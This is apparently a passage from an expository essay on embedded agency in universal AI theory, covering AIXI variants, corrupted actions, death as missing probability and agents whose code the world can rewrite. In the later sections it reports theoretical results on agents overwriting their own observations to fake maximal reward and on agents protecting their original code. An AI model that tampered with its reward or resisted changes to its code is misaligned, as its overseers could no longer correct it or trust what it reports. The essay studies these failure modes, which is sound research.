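Whether Xia's plan works depends on what the magnet affects. If it slows the arm, AIXI chooses the same action and sees a different result, so it learns about the arm as it learns about anything else in its environment. If the magnet disturbs the computation that chooses the action, the history will contain an action that AIXI would not have chosen. AIXI treats recorded actions as inputs and doesn't try to explain them, so it learns what the action led to but never learns that the magnet caused the action. It keeps assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.

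### What a self-model can learn about damage

Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave.

Suppose working in a safe room earns a reward of 0.5. In a hot room, the right action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, but radiation makes the robot take a wrong action 80% of the time. The history records the actions the robot actually takes. AIXI learns that the right action always earns 1, so it values the hot room at 1. It keeps going back, each time planning to take the right action, and earns 0.2 on average. Self-AIXI's policy mixture ζ learns that the robot takes the right action in hot rooms only 20% of the time, so Self-AIXI values the hot room at 0.2 and works in the safe room.

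So a self-model can represent a kind of damage that AIXI can't. An agent with a joint prior has the same advantage if it plans one step ahead, but a full planner doesn't, because it ignores its self-model. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. In the earlier island example, where the agent wrongly expected to drown, planning every later step would get it off the island. But the same planning would keep the robot from learning that it loses control in hot rooms.

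Wyeth's preferred agent, self-reflective AIXI, plans one step ahead with a joint prior and a reflective oracle. If two conditions hold, its Q-values become accurate even when something in the world corrupts its actions. The oracle must be able to compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and the corruption must leave every action at least some fixed chance of occurring. Under the second condition, the corruption itself makes the agent explore, whereas Kim and Lee had to add exploration deliberately.

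Hutter and Wyeth also found a way to repair AIXI without a self-model. At every step, their "hardened AIXI" recalculates what it would have done in the past, and treats any difference between that and what happened as caused by the world. In the example, it would conclude that it had chosen the right action every time and that the hot room gave a reward of 1 only 20% of the time, so it too would value the hot room at 0.2.

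### What passes through the action channel

One reply is that a learned self-model still predicts only the agent's actions. Self-AIXI's ζ is a mixture of policies, so it can represent damage to the agent's computer only as changed behavior. Two computers that would act alike after every history implement the same policy, even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity. A policy must also give an action after every history, so ζ can represent a crushed computer only as a policy that repeats some default action forever.

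The agents in the table also assume that their record of the history is perfect. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops this assumption, because a real agent's memory is part of the world and the world can change it. The paper shows that in some environments that can change an agent's memory, the agent can act optimally only if it behaves randomly. AIXI never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal when the record is reliable.

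The reply is correct about what the self-model represents, but an agent may not need to represent more than this to choose well. Its rewards arrive as percepts, so if it predicts its actions and percepts accurately, its predictions already account for any effect a hidden part of its hardware has on its rewards. The difficulty is predicting accurately in situations it has never been in.

Suppose the robot sees an anvil crush another robot's computer, and the other robot stops moving. This gives Self-AIXI no new reason to expect that it would stop too, just as it learned nothing about its own swimming from watching its copy swim. An agent with a coupled prior can consider universes in which the same physical laws produce both robots' actions, so it can learn what an anvil would do to it without being hit by one. This is a good argument for joint prediction, but only if the prior gives enough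 weight to such universes.

### Death as the end of the history

AIXI's percept probabilities may add up to less than 1, and one can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) credits this reading to Jarryd Martin and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that the missing probability is equivalent to the chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

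Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With γ = 0.5, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so an agent that knows this environment chooses action 1.

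The agent avoids the dangerous action only because death counts as 0 and the rewards for living are higher. Subtracting 1 from every reward wouldn't change the choices of an agent that couldn't die, but it makes this agent take the dangerous action, because always taking action 1 is then worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3. If every reward were negative, death would be the best possible outcome. Martin and colleagues studied the suicidal behavior that results.

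Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and no algorithm can identify and remove all those that stop producing output. A program that gets stuck in a loop therefore adds to the missing probability, even if nothing in the world threatens the agent.

They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent then considers every way of assigning that probability to possible futures. They calculate values with the Choquet integral, which here assumes the worst of these futures. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the reward in the worst future is always 0, so this gives the same value as AIXI's usual formula.

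The two readings can lead to different choices if the rewards shift. Suppose a reward of 0 is also possible in the perilous environment, and we again subtract 1 from every reward. The worst future now gives a reward of −1 forever. For an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 0, so it still chooses the safe action 1. An agent that treats the missing probability as death chooses the risky action 2.

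A reflective oracle completes every program's distribution, so no probability is missing. Reflective AIXI must therefore represent death as a state in which percepts keep arriving with zero reward. With either representation of death, AIXI can represent an anvil that ends its rewards, but not one that leaves its computer running but choosing badly.

### Code that the world can rewrite

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place the agent's code inside its environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code. At each step the code produces an action a, which includes a proposal for the next version of the code. The environment returns an observation o, which includes the code c that will actually run next. The agent values an action by

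v(h,a) = Σ ρ(o|ha) [ w u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′)) ]

where the sum runs over observations and h′ is the history after a and o. The agent predicts observations with ρ, u is the utility of a history, and w is the weight given to that point in time.

The term c(h′) is the action the new code would take. In its place, AIXI would use the best action, and Self-AIXI would average over the actions ζ predicts. Self-AIXI has to learn from its past actions how it behaves after a change to its code, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent works this out from the new code. If Ring and Orseau's agent can predict a harmful rewrite, it can avoid the rewrite without having experienced one before.

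Ring and Orseau use this setup to study a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They describe an environment that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it stops taking action 0, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

They also give the agents a "delusion box", a device that lets them overwrite their own observations. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to set its reward to 1. If it expects an average reward r without the box, it starts using the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2−r) to the box's existence, which is two thirds for r = 0.5. After that, only a change to its code can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau conclude that a reward-maximising agent that knows its environment behaves exactly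 like the survival agent. They argue this for a special case in which the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0.

An agent that represents its own code may protect that code while ignoring the task its designers had in mind. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. AIXI doesn't anticipate these consequences, because it expects to choose the best actions whatever happens to its program. Self-AIXI anticipates them only as far as its self-model, ζ, has learned how the modified agent would act.

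### The cost of thinking

None of the five agents accounts for the time and energy its thinking takes. Nate Soares illustrates the problem with a box that contains ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or it can solve a very hard computational problem to crack the box open and take all ten. But the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's computer. Soares argues that AIXI can't foresee this because it doesn't understand that a physical machine computes its choices.

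Wyeth finds this example unconvincing. A program that approximates AIXI and controls which computations it runs would learn what usually follows them, including heat. But this doesn't apply to the exact agents, which can't choose their computations because their definitions require every relevant value before each action. Wyeth adds that they would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

Wyeth and Hutter say that the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one, is its unbounded computation, which leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A faster processor could not improve the agent's choices, because the agent is already defined as computing them exactly. Real agents might gain a great deal from better hardware, but the theory provides no way to work out how much that hardware is worth to them.

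One reader, commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, goes further and argues that such ideals can't guide real agents at all. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but that doesn't mean the player is approximating this method. Another reader replies that searching every line of play to the end is also impossible, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. In chess, the ideal method can be turned into a practical one because it is clear where to cut the search short. But the known procedure for approximating a reflective oracle doesn't show which of its steps a limited agent could skip.

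### Agents as bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the channel of actions and percepts. They start from agents whose code the environment can rewrite, then let the environment run the code as well. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent and is read and written like the others.

Let πₜ now stand for the contents of the agent's tape at time t. The value of the contents so far is

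V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ|π₁…πₜ₋₁) [ γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

where the sum runs over everything the tape might contain next. Here ρ is a model of the world, ideally one that includes everything the designers know about it. The function u gives each sequence of contents a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits, that has the highest value V(π₁).

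AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every step, while this one takes averages, because the laws of the world determine what the agent does. Its only maximum is over initial programs, which the designers choose among before the agent starts running. After the first step, the world determines how long the program becomes and how much computing time it gets. The model therefore includes the agent's hardware, the resources its thinking uses and the possibility of its death.

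Orseau and Ring give an example in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. The agent may drift across the grid, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear.

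This definition doesn't require a self-model. Orseau and Ring score every initial program on what happens when the world runs it. This avoids the need for a theory of self-reference, which seems to arise because an agent that calculates the effects of its actions also changes the world by calculating. The best program may or may not model itself. In the cellular automaton, for example, a heart surrounded by simple patterns that absorb gliders might last a long time without predicting anything.

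Wyeth and Hutter say that this framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their doubt seems justified, since the best program depends almost entirely on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Orseau and Ring state one general result, which is negative. If an environment contains the agent's code, its rewards can depend on that code. So for every agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent 1, which means that no agent does as well as all others in every environment.

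Later work added assumptions to draw more conclusions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that rewrite their code only if they can prove that the change meets a certain standard of safety. The standard has to rule out obviously bad changes while allowing obviously good ones.

Orseau and Ring's definition still relies on a point of view outside the agent, because someone has to use ρ to compare the possible initial programs. They acknowledge that the programmers are also part of the world, so the world's initial conditions ultimately determine which program the programmers write.
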